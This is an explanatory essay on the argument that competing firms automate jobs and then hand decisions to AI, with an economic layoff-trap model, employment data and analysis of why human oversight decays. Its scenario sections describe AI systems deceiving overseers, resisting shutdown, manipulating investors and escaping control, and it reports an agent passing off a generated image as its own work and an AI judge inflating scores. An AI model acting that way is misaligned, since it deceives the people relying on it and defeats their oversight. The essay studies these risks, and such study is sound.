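# Competitive pressure on firms to automate jobs and cede decisions to AI

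## The argument and its sources

Some AI safety researchers argue that ordinary business competition could end human control of the economy. In their account, firms competing on cost and speed replace workers with AI because it is cheaper. They then hand over management and judgment too, because people have become the slowest part of the business, and firms that refuse lose customers to rivals that do this. Nobody intends to put AI in charge, but each firm keeps responding to its competitors until people no longer control the economy. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) gave the argument its best-known form in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which describes an "AI race" with a corporate half and a military half. All three worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that Hendrycks directs.

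An imaginary insurance company, for example, starts with an AI system that drafts letters to claimants, and a clerk reads every letter before it goes out. After a good year the company lets the system settle small claims from start to finish, then all motor claims, and most of the claims department leaves. The head of claims still decides which cases to fight, how much money to set aside for bad years and when to tighten the rules. A rival uses software to make those choices hour by hour, and the rival settles claims faster and charges less. The head of claims begins to approve the system's recommendations in batches, without reading them all. A year later the company drops the approval step because by then it only causes delay.

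The company had automated jobs when the clerks left, but it ceded decisions only when it dropped the approval step. The AI system, which had previously done work that a person directed, then had the authority to choose and act. Most of the difficulty in the argument is in showing how automating jobs leads to ceding decisions.

### The 2023 text

Hendrycks and colleagues sort catastrophic risks from AI by their cause. People may misuse AI on purpose, organisations may have accidents with it, and AI systems may escape control. The structural cause is the AI race, in which competition drives people to use AI unsafely even though this is in nobody's interest. They concede that competition between companies often gives consumers better products, but they name two ways it goes wrong. Those who gain most from an activity have reason to disregard the harm it does to others, and firms under intense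 pressure put short-term results ahead of long-term ones.

The paper then describes two races, both of which it calls a corporate AI race. In the first, AI developers cut corners on safety to release products sooner. The AI example is Microsoft, whose chief executive announced a race when the company launched its AI search engine in February 2023, a few weeks before its chatbot threatened users. The other examples are older and come from other industries. Ford planned the Pinto in only 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing hurried an airliner to market to compete with Airbus, and two crashes killed 346 people. In Bhopal, India, a Union Carbide subsidiary cut spending on maintenance and training before the 1984 gas leak that killed thousands. On this reasoning, careful AI developers are slower and lose to developers who take less care.

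In the second race, firms of every kind compete by replacing staff with AI and then giving it authority. This is the race that bears on who controls the economy. The disasters at Ford, Boeing and Union Carbide are not evidence for it, because managers there kept all their authority and used it badly. The two races also need different remedies. A government that held a handful of developers to strict safety tests might end the first race without ending the second, since a thoroughly tested AI system is, if anything, easier to put in charge of a department. The two are easy to confuse. *AI Race*, a short restatement for students on the website of an AI safety textbook, opens with a warning about the eventual loss of human control of economies, but its only review question about corporations concerns companies that skimp on safety testing.

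The passage on the automated economy, little more than a page long, starts by comparing a company that declines to use AI to a clothing maker with manual looms competing against industrial ones. Hendrycks and colleagues then turn to mass unemployment. They quote the economist Wassily Leontief, who predicted in 1952 that machines would replace more and more workers, and explain why his prediction, which has so far failed, might now come true. They argue that earlier machines made human labour more productive, whereas advanced AI would act as an agent, a system that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal without instruction at each step. A human-level agent could by definition do whatever a person can. It could also work around the clock, run in many copies and process information far faster. People without work would then depend on whoever owned the AI systems. The same reasoning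 applies to AI research, where ten thousand copies of a capable AI researcher, each working at a hundred times human speed, might do decades of work in months.

The last step is enfeeblement, the loss of the skills and knowledge people would need to run things without AI. This could happen, they write, even if society provides for everyone who has lost a job. In their scenario, problems grow faster and more complicated, partly because of AI, and the only workable response is to rely on it even more. People then have little reason to learn how anything works, and humanity is "no longer in effective control".

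In the text, competition leads the clothing maker to buy the industrial loom, but people hand over decisions because they will find it convenient. This change of cause is not acknowledged. The loom example doesn't cover handing over decisions, since a mill owner with the newest looms still decides what to weave. Convenience may well be enough to make people do so, but that claim needs different evidence from a claim about competition.

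The competitive motive for ceding decisions appears a few pages later, in a fictional story called "Autonomous Economy". People begin by giving AI systems small tasks such as drafting emails. The systems do these better than people can, so they get more work and less supervision. Companies find that they can gain on rivals by automating whole processes or departments, and the rivals follow to keep up. AI systems make more and more of the decisions and deal increasingly with each other, and business speeds up because they weigh information so quickly. People can no longer follow events, so it makes sense to cede more control, which speeds things up further. This loop ends in a fully autonomous economy. People lose the ability to look after themselves, and as they turn to AI for company, they lose the habit of cooperating with each other. Some come to believe that AI systems deserve rights,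 which rules out switching some of them off. Meanwhile, competition has favoured systems with selfish traits such as deception and self-preservation. When these systems begin to do harm, nobody can stop them, and the story ends in catastrophe.

The strongest idea in the story is the feedback between delegation and speed. A company that lets AI make its decisions quickens the pace for every company it deals with, which gives them a reason to do the same, even if the AI decides no better than a person would. The story is weaker in leaving out courts, regulators, insurers and owners who resist automation. Its final disaster also depends on a separate assumption that competition produces selfish AI. Without that assumption, the story ends in dependence, which is bad in a different way. Hendrycks and colleagues nonetheless judge that a failure to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of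 an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. That judgment also covers the military race, and they offer it as their view, without a supporting estimate.

### Earlier versions

Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, predates the best-known statement of the idea. It describes a company that makes batteries for electric cars. At first everyone connected with the company has some purpose beyond profit. The inventor believes in progress, the workers have families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys the car to take her child to soccer. The company then replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software that runs the business, and each replacement is good for profits. Then an automated fund buys the shares, the batteries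 go into trucks that haul raw materials for similar companies, and the economy keeps growing but no longer serves anybody.

Alexander raised the best objection himself. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones sold to those companies, so every chain of customers should end in a human being, as should every chain of ownership. A loop without people would have to form by accident, for example if a steel company and a maker of mining robots came to trade only with each other. Or the economy could drift away from human purposes if each of a hundred layers of suppliers served the next one slightly wrongly. He did not expect this future, because he thought that superintelligent AI would emerge abruptly in a laboratory before an economy could grow up around it. A narrower worry remains even if people are still the owners and the customers, because governments would have to restrain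 companies that are better at finding loopholes than any official is at closing them.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, shifted the emphasis to measurement in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argues that machine learning is good at achieving goals that someone can score quickly and much less good at achieving whatever the score stands for. Profit is one such score. A company can raise it by serving customers, but with enough optimising power it can also raise it by manipulating them and capturing its regulators. In his scenario, investors still own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the profits to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing that they have had an effect. For a time people notice these failures and repair the measures, but eventually the repairs also become too complicated for them. Competition keeps anyone from stopping,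 because states that slow down fall behind economically and militarily.

That is the slow part of Christiano's scenario. In the fast part, AI systems that seek influence behave well as long as it benefits them, then fail together during a crisis such as a war or a serious cyberattack. In a quieter variant, leaders keep their nominal authority but one day find that the institutions under them ignore an order. All of this assumes that people fail at the technical problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators intend. In the discussion beneath the post, Christiano said his median expectation was that people would solve that problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman, in a reply, doubted that the slow decline could last. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to undo the damage, and people who had lost the power to do so would soon lose nearly everything.

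*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) makes competition the main cause. In Andrew Critch's story, technology companies sell "management assistant" software that reads a firm's cash flows and messages and recommends decisions, and managers discover that it can direct their staff without them. Firms that do not automate their decisions this way begin to fall behind. The most automated firms increasingly trade with each other in materials, construction and utilities, and form a "production web" that can run without anyone outside it. Software and robots replace the remaining workers only after this, and those workers leave with generous retirement packages. Goods are plentiful and cheap, so lawyers cannot show that consumers are harmed. Board members cannot tell whether the companies serve humanity or merely appease it. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and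 oxygen.

Critch tells the story three times. In the second version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In the third, banks automate themselves to keep up, and countries with strict rules relax them or lose ground to countries without. All three versions end the same way, and Critch calls such a pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that reaches the same outcome whoever takes each step. If competition works like this, fixing one company or one AI system will not be enough. Critch thinks two remedies would be useful together and are arguably both necessary. One is to give the companies and AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside, and the other is to reduce the competitive pressure itself to a tolerable level. The three versions illustrate the robustness of the process but do not establish it, because Critch chose the ending each time.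 A company whose software faithfully served its shareholders would also have no reason to keep producing until the air ran out. Critch explains this behavior by saying that the systems' real objectives are opaque products of their training. So even in this story, where competition is the main cause, extinction requires misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their developers or users did not intend.

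The argument has two other sources. In an interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano (2021) explained that people could not take back what they had delegated to something like a hundred billion AI workers, because they would have no other way of getting the work done and the workers would be able to stop them. *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, an essay by Hendrycks (2023) for Time magazine, illustrates the process with a single company. Its chief executive lets an AI assistant draft emails and suggest purchases, later gives it the inbox and the bank accounts, and checks on it less as months pass without an error. The executive then gives it open-ended assignments, such as designing the next product, and hands over more after seeing more cautious companies fall behind, until the job of running the company is "largely nominal". Hendrycks gives two reasons for the handover, the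 assistant's good record and the fear of rivals, and the first would apply just as strongly to a monopolist.

### Seven premises

None of these writers sets the argument out premise by premise. Put together from their versions, it runs as follows.

1. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most of the work that firms pay for.
2. Rivalry makes firms adopt it, including firms that would prefer not to.
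3. As AI does more of the work, and does it faster, human oversight (any checking, limiting or correcting of what AI systems do) becomes the slow and costly step.
4. Firms therefore let authority follow the work, and cede decisions to AI.
5. Firms that hold back, and keep people in charge, lose to firms that do not.
6. Once enough firms have done this, the change becomes irreversible.
7. The result is catastrophic.

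The first two premises concern jobs, while the third, fourth and fifth concern control and do not follow from them. A firm can automate all of its clerical work and still have a handful of people decide every rule, limit and exception. Managers can also be displaced before workers, as in Critch's first account, where the managers lose their function while most workers still have their jobs. The sixth premise applies to both jobs and control, since a country might find it hard to rebuild either a workforce or the habit of running its own companies. The seventh depends on what AI systems do with the authority they hold and on what counts as a catastrophe. Other writers describe a similar process, which they call gradual disempowerment, and treat the loss of human influence as the harm itself.

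The step from automating jobs to ceding control needs its own argument because it saves little in pay. Suppose the insurer from the beginning had 400 clerks at $50,000 a year and one head of claims at $250,000. Automating the clerks' work would save up to $20 million a year. Removing the head of claims would save another $250,000, or about 1% as much. That saving is almost no reason to remove the head of claims, so the reason has to be that keeping a person in the job causes delay, worse decisions, or both. The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 3, and premise 5 needs evidence separate from premise 2. The loom comparison shows what happens to a firm that refuses the machine, but not what happens to one that buys the best machine available and requires a person to approve each action before it takes effect.

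OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that coding agents now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. This is OpenAI's account of itself at a single moment, but it shows that a leading company in a highly competitive business can automate its work extensively while people keep authority over decisions.

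### What AI agents can do in late 2026

Premise 1 was speculation when Alexander wrote and still largely a forecast in 2023. By the end of 2026 there is a good deal of evidence to judge it by. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year.

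AI agents' success varies by task, even within one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, double the share in March. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents managed 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

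Outside software and research, the figures are lower but rising fast. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. At launch, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026) reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, with a budget of $150 per project. Projects that had taken people longer were no harder for the agents, so METR's measure does not carry over to this kind of work. For now, AI is also bad at checking the work. When the center tried replacing its human judges with an AI judge, the AI judge credited two newer models with more than twice their true success rate. One of those models had submitted an attractive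 picture from an image generator instead of a rendering of its own crude 3D model, which a judge can catch only by opening the project file.

Tests closer to an actual job are harder still. Epoch AI, a research institute, gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard the institute sets for an employee. The two models in the title lead Epoch's general index of AI capability. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, warn against reading high scores as the end-to-end automation of a profession, because benchmark tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. The same caution would apply to a high score on the freelance index.

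Premise 1 is therefore true of many tasks, and the number is growing quickly, but it is not yet true of most whole jobs. An employer willing to break jobs into tasks can start automating now, though a system that can replace an entire employee may be some time away.

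## Why competing firms replace workers, and how far they have gone

Competition to automate usually does more good than harm. Suppose the insurer with 400 clerks automates their work and saves $15 million a year after paying for the software. Its rivals do the same, and because they compete for the same drivers, most of the saving goes into lower premiums. Drivers spend the money on other things, such as dentists and restaurants, which then hire more people. Some of the clerks find work there, and others find it in new kinds of jobs, such as reviewing claims that the software rejects, though a clerk of 58 may never earn as much again.

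The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call the creation of new work for people the reinstatement effect. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) accept that displacement has largely corrected itself in the past, but cite evidence that it has intensified over the last four decades and that new work has not always kept pace.

A firm can have a reason to automate even without competitors. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models a single organisation and leaves out rival firms. The organisation gives a task to AI whenever AI costs less than a person, after allowing for the risks that the AI will make mistakes, break rules or damage the organisation's reputation, and that the person will make mistakes, miss work or quit. A monopolist would apply the same rule. So a company replacing its clerks because software is cheaper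 is not, by itself, evidence of competitive pressure. To blame competition, one has to show that it leads firms to over-automate, meaning to automate more than would be best for all of them together.

### The layoff trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe one way this could happen. Workers are also customers. A firm that dismisses a worker saves all of that worker's pay but loses only a small part of the sales that vanish when the worker stops spending. Its rivals lose the rest. Economists call this cost to others an externality, and the firm does not count it when deciding whether to dismiss the worker.

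Their model has N identical firms that sell the same product. Each position in a firm consists of one task, which yields one unit of output whether a person or an AI system does it. A worker costs w and AI costs c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. Some tasks are harder to automate than others, so a firm that automates a share α of its tasks also pays (k/2)α² per position to fit AI into the business, where k measures how difficult this is.

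Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the sector's product. A worker who loses a job recovers a fraction η of the old wage, through a new job or benefits. The sector therefore loses ℓ = λ(1 − η)w in sales for each displaced worker. All the firms sell at one price and share the sales equally, so each of them loses ℓ/N, no matter which firm dismissed the worker. Compared with a world without automation, a firm's profit per position changes by

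sα − (k/2)α² − ℓᾱ

where ᾱ is the average share that all the firms automate. If one firm automates slightly more, it gains s, pays a further kα in friction and loses ℓ/N in sales. It stops where the gain equals the two costs:

α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms could set one rate for everybody, they would count the whole loss ℓ instead of a fraction of it, and would choose

α = (s − ℓ)/k

The gap between the two is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, which grows with the number of firms. (A result below 0 means no automation, and a result above 1 means that firms automate everything.)

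With a wage of 1, an AI cost of 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3 and k = 1, s is 0.7 and ℓ is 0.35. If five firms compete, each automates 63% of its tasks and gains about 0.022 per position. If each automated 35%, the best share for them as a group, each would gain 0.061.

| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Gain in profit per position | Workers' income per position (1 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
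| 1 | 35% | 0.061 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 53% | 0.046 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 63% | 0.022 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 68% | 0.006 | 0.52 |
| Very many | 70% | 0 | 0.51 |

A monopolist stops at 35% because every lost sale is its own. With very many firms, competition eats up the entire gain from automation.

Firms would automate past 35% even if they could foresee the result. Suppose all five have seen the table and agree to stop at 35%. If four keep the agreement, the fifth can earn 0.100 by going to 63%, compared with 0.061 by staying at 35%. If the other four break it, a firm that stays at 35% ends up 0.017 below where it started, whereas joining them would have put it 0.022 above. Going to 63% is more profitable in both cases, and a firm cannot easily check how much its rivals have automated. A pact among only three of the five would bring its members down to 49%.

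In this model, each firm chooses 63% whatever the others do, whereas in Hendrycks and colleagues' story of the looms, one firm buys the machine because its rival has. A firm that holds back earns less but does not lose its customers. Competition does the damage by spreading the cost of each layoff over many firms. Firms race each other only in an extension of the model, in which AI also produces more per task than a person does. A firm that automates more than its rivals can then take sales from them, so they all try to, and the gains cancel out. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. This effect widens the gap further, and it comes closer to the premise that rivalry makes firms adopt AI when they would prefer not to.

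The remedy in the model is a tax on each automated task, equal to the part of the lost sales that falls on other firms. In the example, the tax would be 28% of the wage and would bring automation at all five firms back to 35%. A universal basic income supports demand, but a firm benefits equally whether or not it automates, so each firm still chooses 63%. A tax on profits also leaves the choice unchanged, because it takes the same proportion of a large profit as of a small one. Even a law that gave workers all the profits would reduce automation only to 58%, because workers spend half of their income in the sector.

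### How much depends on the assumptions

The basic model holds wages fixed, but workers who compete for fewer jobs may accept lower pay, which makes replacing them less attractive. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that this narrows the gap but doesn't close it. In the example, the wage would have to fall by about two thirds, to 0.32, before the five firms stopped automating, and workers would then earn barely more than the software costs.

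The model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. This is its clearest difference from the insurer's case, where the savings went to drivers who spent them. If owners spent half of their profits on the sector's product, each firm would still automate 58%, and 35% would still be best. The gap closes only if owners spend all their profits there. Owners tend to spend less of an extra dollar than workers do, so it is reasonable to assume that they spend less, but zero is extreme.

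More depends on η, the share of lost income that workers recover. At η = 1 the gap disappears, and above 1 competition causes too little automation. If displaced workers moved into jobs that paid 20% more, the five firms would automate 72% of their tasks when 80% would be best for them, because each firm would capture only a fifth of the extra sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think η is more likely to be below 1, because people who lost their jobs in earlier episodes suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. That research followed the individuals who lost their jobs, but demand depends on total income, including the pay of anyone else who finds work because of automation. Total income can recover even if the displaced workers' earnings never do.

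A value of λ = 0.5 is also odd for a single industry, because it means that workers spend half of their income on one product. If the insurer's clerks spend 2% of their pay on motor insurance, the gap with five firms is about one percentage point instead of 28, and nearly all of the lost spending falls on other industries. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas see this as a reason to think that a one-sector model understates the problem, and for the economy as a whole they may be right. But it also weakens the link with competition, because an insurance monopoly would ignore restaurants' lost sales just as five rival insurers do. Breaking up or merging firms within an industry would therefore make little difference.

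As AI becomes easier to use, the gap first grows and then shrinks. It widens from 28 percentage points to 44 as the friction k falls from 1 to 0.63, then narrows. At k = 0.35 every firm automates everything, which is also what the owners would have chosen together. In the most extreme version of the trap, all firms replace all their workers and every owner wishes that nobody had. This requires that there be no friction and that AI save less than it destroys in sales, which on these numbers means AI must cost more than 65% of a worker's wage. If AI is very cheap and easy to install, the owners are not trapped. Workers still lose most of their income, which may be much worse, but that is a conflict over who gets the gains.

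Another problem with the claim that both sides lose is that it counts the lower price only as damage to the sellers, though in the insurer's case the lower price was the benefit. In the basic model, the sector makes and sells exactly as much after automation as before, at a lower price. If nearly all of the demand came from the sector's own workers, the price would fall about as far as their income. They could still buy everything the sector makes, but would have less to spend on anything else. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge, when discussing more productive AI, that their measure of welfare understates the gains from cheaper goods.

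The trap is best understood as a warning about a period in which AI displaces people faster than they find new work. It is a model of lost demand and has no bearing on who controls firms. Owners choose how much to automate in every version, and a firm with no employees would still have an owner making its decisions.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas review other reasons economists have given to expect too much automation. Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi argue that displaced workers who cannot borrow suffer while they look for new jobs, and that firms ignore this harm. Acemoglu and Restrepo worry about "so-so" automation, which displaces workers without raising productivity much. They argue separately that firms may automate well-paid jobs to avoid paying workers a premium, even if this produces nothing extra. João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles justify a tax on robots that falls to zero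 as older workers, who chose their occupations before the robots arrived, retire. These may be better reasons to worry about automation than the layoff trap, but they do not support an argument about competition, because each problem would arise even with a single firm.

### The employment record

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from US payrolls. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms that together employ more than 26 million people. The study followed a fixed set of these firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or help with.

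They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Young workers are the exception. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in the other three. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

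The difference for young workers came from hiring, not from a higher rate of job loss. Departures became rarer at every level of exposure, and fell at least as much where exposure was highest. Firms are mainly recruiting fewer people rather than replacing those they have, which spares current staff but removes posts in which beginners learn the work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that firms have adjusted the number of jobs rather than basic pay, so the layoff trap's assumption of fixed wages is, so far, less unrealistic than it looks.

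It is harder to say how much of this decline AI caused, but there is some evidence that it contributed. Anthropic publishes data on whether people hand tasks over to its Claude models or work on them with the model's help. Young people's employment has grown more slowly in occupations where handing tasks over is more common, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in that kind of use. There is no such pattern in occupations where people more often work with the model, and employment of workers over 40 has grown slightly faster there. The gap has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the technology industry is excluded.

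Education is the main obstacle to attributing the gap to AI. Before any adjustment, young people's employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed group. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference falls to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well brings it to 8 points, with a standard error of nearly 6, so it could be zero. The education adjustment may remove some of AI's effect, because language models are good at the knowledge that universities teach. But some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as descriptive facts, not as estimates of what AI caused. AI seems likely to have affected the hiring of young people, but the 19% figure does not measure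 the size of that effect.

The French evidence is similar. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do the work or assist with it. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Terminations fell too, and firms that use AI intensively do not differ noticeably from other firms in their total employment.

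One reason may be that most firms have not got very far with AI. Genre and Parpais (2026), in *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises*, surveyed about 7,000 French firms between February and April. Two thirds of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mostly in a limited or experimental way, and 31% of the firms using it had noticed a gain in productivity. 38% of firms said the main obstacle to using it more was a lack of uses. Firms expected larger productivity gains and a moderate fall in employment over the next three years.

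Layoff announcements look more dramatic. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. According to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026), employers cited AI for 20,992 cuts in November, 28% of the month's total. They attributed 142,393 cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. Technology companies used to account for most of these announcements, but in November consumer goods makers and insurers joined them. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons that month, their highest monthly total on record, and Allstate cited AI as a factor in its cuts. Procter & Gamble plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly because of AI.

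These are large increases in a small number. About 160 million people work in the United States, so the cuts that employers linked to AI this year amount to fewer than one job in a thousand. Announced cuts for all reasons fell by 41%, to 692,510, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026). Much of that fall reflects the end of a purge of the federal workforce, to which Challenger, Gray & Christmas's *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) attributes 293,753 cuts in 2025. Excluding the purge, the total would still be about a fifth lower.

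### Whether rivalry caused the cuts

The reason an employer gives for cutting jobs is weak evidence of the real one. Employers attributed 142 cuts to AI in December 2025, 1,265 in October 2026 and 20,992 in November. The sixteenfold rise from October to November is too fast to reflect improvements in AI. The count depends on when a few large companies announce their plans, some of which will take years to carry out, and on the reasons they choose to give. Chief executives have a motive to cite AI because it makes them sound modern, while citing falling sales or hiring too many people a few years ago invites questions about what went wrong.

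The best-known case is Block, the payments company run by Jack Dorsey, which cut about 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs in February 2026. Dorsey said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and that within a year "the majority of companies will reach the same conclusion". Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite Block as evidence that firms are heading for the cliff. But by Dorsey's account Block was ahead of other companies, so it could hardly have been copying them. He may have wanted to move before they caught up, which would be a competitive motive, but a monopolist who believed AI could do the work would have made the same cut. The industry also faced other pressures that month. Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* quotes Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that counts the cuts, who called AI "the big story" but also named regulation, weak digital advertising, and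 higher labor and financing costs.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also write, citing CNBC, that more than 100,000 technology workers lost their jobs in 2025 and that employers named AI as a primary driver in more than half of the cases. This is hard to reconcile with Challenger's count, in which technology companies announced 153,536 cuts in the first eleven months of 2025 and employers in all industries attributed 54,836 cuts to AI in the full year. Even if all of those 54,836 had been in technology, AI would account for little more than a third of the technology cuts.

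Their evidence that competition speeds up adoption is weaker still. They cite a 2025 study by Boshuo Li, Ni Huang and Wei Shi, which found that firms whose treatment of workers attracted media attention favored AI automation over other information technology in their investments. This is evidence about outside pressure, but the pressure came from journalists rather than rivals.

A proper test would compare similar firms that differ in whether their close competitors had adopted AI, and see whether those with AI-using competitors then adopted it too. The employment studies are designed differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations, and they warn that comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not can also mislead, because firms choose whether to adopt and their choice can affect other firms. For example, an adopter might need fewer workers per sale but win enough customers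 to keep its headcount the same, while a rival without AI loses business and lays people off. So firms could be racing to automate even though total employment does not differ between French firms that use AI heavily and other French firms. That finding is still evidence against an extreme race, in which adopters are cutting most of their staff or firms without AI are collapsing.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest testing their model by looking at profits. Technology that cuts costs normally raises profits, so if profits fell during mass layoffs, especially in industries with many small firms, the model would be a good explanation. They concede that displacement has not reached the necessary scale. Prices offer an earlier sign, because a firm forced to automate by cheaper rivals should expect to charge less itself. The French firms in Genre and Parpais's survey expect AI to raise their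 productivity and reduce their staff over the next three years, but they do not expect to cut their prices significantly.

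## Why human oversight costs more as AI improves

Since the insurer would save so little by removing the head of claims, the case for ceding control depends on premise 3, that oversight becomes the slow and costly step. Some of that premise is simple arithmetic and hard to dispute. It is less clear how much pressure this puts on firms to cede control, because they can oversee an AI system without approving everything it does.

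### Delay

Suppose a job takes ten hours, nine for the work and one for a manager's sign-off. Skipping the sign-off would make the firm 1.1 times as fast, which is rarely worth the risk. Then AI does the nine hours of work 100 times faster, in about five and a half minutes. The job now takes 1.09 hours, and the sign-off is 92% of that. Skipping it would now make the firm 12 times as fast.

| Speed of the work compared with a person | Total time with sign-off | Sign-off as a share of the total | Speed-up from skipping it |
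|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 10 hours | 10% | 1.1 times |
| 10 times | 1 hour 54 minutes | 53% | 2.1 times |
| 100 times | 1 hour 5 minutes | 92% | 12 times |
| 1,000 times | 1 hour 1 minute | 99% | 112 times |

The manager still takes an hour to sign off. When people did the work, the careful firm delivered in ten hours and a careless rival in nine, and few customers would have changed suppliers over that difference. With AI working at 100 times human speed, the careful firm takes 65 minutes and the rival about five. Further speedups also help the careful firm less and less. Going from 100 to 1,000 times human speed saves it only about five minutes, so it gains almost nothing from paying for better AI unless it shortens or removes the sign-off. Computer engineers call this pattern Amdahl's law.

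Speed matters much more in some businesses than in others. A driver whose car will spend two weeks in the repair shop does not care whether the insurer takes an hour to approve the claim. But the sign-off also limits how much work the firm can do. In an eight-hour day, the AI system can finish about 89 jobs, and the manager can sign off on eight. The firm would need 11 managers to keep up with one AI system, even if no customer minded waiting. Otherwise it has to leave the system idle for most of the day or let the managers spend less time on each job.

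All of this assumes that a person signs off each job separately, which a firm need not require.

### Paying people to pay attention

A manager's sign-off is useful only if the manager reads the work, and as AI improves, there are fewer errors to find. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, describe a "human-AI contracting paradox," in which, as an AI's errors become rarer, it costs a firm more to make sure that people check its work carefully.

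For example, suppose that each check takes a reviewer $1 worth of effort and always catches any error, and that the employer pays a bonus for each error caught. If the AI makes errors in 10% of cases, the reviewer catches an average of one error per ten checks, so the bonus must be at least $10 to make checking worthwhile. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the bonus must be at least $1,000.

The employer still pays only $1 per check on average. But catching an error now costs $1,000 instead of $10, and the employer should pay that only if the error would have done more than $1,000 in damage. The arrangement also becomes unpleasant for the reviewer, who would wait about a month for each bonus at 50 checks a day.

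The total bill rises as well if the employer can see only whether the final result is correct, and not whether the reviewer did anything to make it so. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, work this case out. The AI makes an error with probability p. A reviewer who puts in effort e catches it with probability q(e), and the effort costs c(e). If the employer pays R for each correct result, the reviewer can expect

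R[1 − p(1 − q(e))] − c(e)

A reviewer who makes no effort and passes everything along still earns R almost every time. A little more effort raises the expected pay by only p × R × q′(e), so to make it worth the reviewer's while the employer must pay

R = c′(e) / (p × q′(e))

As p shrinks, R grows in proportion to 1/p. With the numbers above, R is again $10 at an error rate of 10% and $1,000 at 0.1%, but the employer now pays it for every correct result instead of every caught error. Yin and colleagues prove that no payment rule based only on accuracy avoids the problem entirely, although more complicated rules might reduce it. The minimum they establish for such rules grows much more slowly. For a reviewer who does not mind risk, it triples as the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, while R rises a hundredfold.

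The proof assumes that the employer cannot observe effort and cannot fine reviewers who miss something. Real employers can do a little of both. Most reviewers also earn a salary, and they may check carefully out of professional pride or to avoid blame for a disaster. The paradox therefore helps explain why careful checking tends to decay if nobody works to maintain it, but it doesn't predict what reviewers will be paid. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online publication, warns that professional norms alone will not keep people attentive when AI rarely fails.

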